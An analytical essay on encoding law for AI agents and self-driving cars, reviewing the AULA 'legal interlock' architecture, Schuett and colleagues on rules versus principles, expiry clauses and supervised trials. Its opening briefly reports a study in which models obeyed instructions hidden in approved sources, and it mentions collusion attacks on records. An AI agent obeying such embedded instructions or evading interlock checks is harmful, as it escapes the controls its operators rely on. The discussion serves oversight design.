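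The second study found that models became more vulnerable to instructions hidden in approved sources when the layer presented all those sources as authoritative. Adding a check and another required field in the answer removed this vulnerability in the affected cases. Nannini and colleagues treat a related problem as a central challenge for AI agents, and want limits on an agent's access to other systems to be placed outside the language model.

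When a car's model reads the law directly, replacing the model may also change what "enough room" means in practice, even though no legislator, court or committee has made a decision. The manufacturer would have to test the new model's interpretation much as it tests a revised number. Response time is another obstacle on the road. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the two seconds a model might take to answer. Direct reading is more practical for an agent reviewing an invoice.

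### "Law at the Speed of AI"

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) sets out a detailed design for using open and closed terms together. Blycha and colleagues call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, and intend it mainly for AI agents that act for companies and governments.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The manufacturer first registers the agent, linking it to a person or company with legal responsibility. The manufacturer then signs an instrument, such as a contract or policy, that defines the agent's authority in both ordinary language and code. Before each purchase, separate software called a "legal interlock" checks the order against the instrument. It can allow the order, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or forward it to a central system for a decision. The supplier's interlock can verify the agent's authority, and both sides keep a record.

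Blycha and colleagues combine open-ended wording with code. The instrument might require the agent to "obtain good value" and separately limit each order to €10,000 in code. Nobody has to translate "good value" into a formula, because the limit is not meant to define it. If a supplier asks €9,900 for parts that cost €4,000 elsewhere, the order is within the limit, but a second evaluator, either a person or a language model, can still judge the price poor value and refer the order to someone at the company.

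If the company has not appointed a second evaluator for that clause, the interlock lets the order through. In a later dispute, however, the ordinary words prevail unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A company could therefore breach a duty even though its own software approved the action. This keeps the goal adaptable but denies companies the certainty they want from code.

It also relies on people to handle the difficult cases. If the agent places 1,000 orders a day and the interlock refers 2% of them to a person who spends three minutes on each, the reviews take an hour. At 20%, they would take ten hours, and the person would probably start approving orders without reading them. Blycha and colleagues propose training a model on the person's past decisions. The model could deny an action or ask for another approval, but could never allow something that the instrument prohibits. This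 restriction is sensible, but a model that denied too many orders could also put the company in breach of its contracts.

AULA suits trade between companies better than driving. Two companies can agree in advance how to share a loss, but an injured cyclist has no such agreement and would have to rely on the general law. AULA also has little control over unregistered agents, except that registered companies can refuse to deal with them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the design still needs a formal specification and a full analysis of possible attacks, such as two companies colluding to submit matching false records.

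No results yet show whether AULA reduces harm. Simulations comparing it with existing controls were still under way in November. Blycha and colleagues invite governments and companies to discuss building such systems with them commercially, so independent tests would be particularly useful. They make a good case for recording who authorised an agent and which version of a rule it applied, but their larger claim that economies need this whole architecture has yet to be tested.

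### Other ways to keep law up to date

Schuett and colleagues would start with principles and add rules later, which would delay much of the encoding. They warn against too much detail even in voluntary standards. For example, companies have often used human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggests that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A standard that required the older technique could hold back the newer one. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies set a level of resistance to misuse and let companies choose the technique. For reporting, however, regulators already know enough to specify what information they need.

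This advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and companies are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules may be better where these assumptions fail. The best balance between rules and principles can differ even within a single car, because engineers understand braking distances well enough to encode them now but know much less about how to prove that a neural network will recognise every pedestrian. A small maker of delivery robots may also need detailed rules that a large AI company could do without. Regulation can start with detailed rules and become more principle-based later, as American nuclear regulation did.

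Expiry clauses would deal with neglect more directly. If a rule lapses after five years unless someone renews it, a legislature or committee has to look at it again. Busy officials might still renew everything without reading it, or let a useful rule lapse. Goal-based law reduces the second risk because the goal remains in force when the detail expires. Encoded rules need more care, since a car that deleted its minimum distance from cyclists when the rule expired might have nothing to replace it with. A safer approach would be for the car to keep the old distance while its maker lost the legal benefit of following it and had to show that it still met the goal.

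Both principles and rules depend on knowledge that supervised trials can provide. A regulator could test different passing distances with 50 cars on selected streets for a year, monitoring them closely and keeping the power to stop the trial. The trial would be far too small to measure the risk of deaths, but the cars would pass cyclists many thousands of times, so the regulator could learn how often each distance led to a near miss or forced the car into the oncoming lane. A committee could use those results to choose a distance before encoding it for every car.
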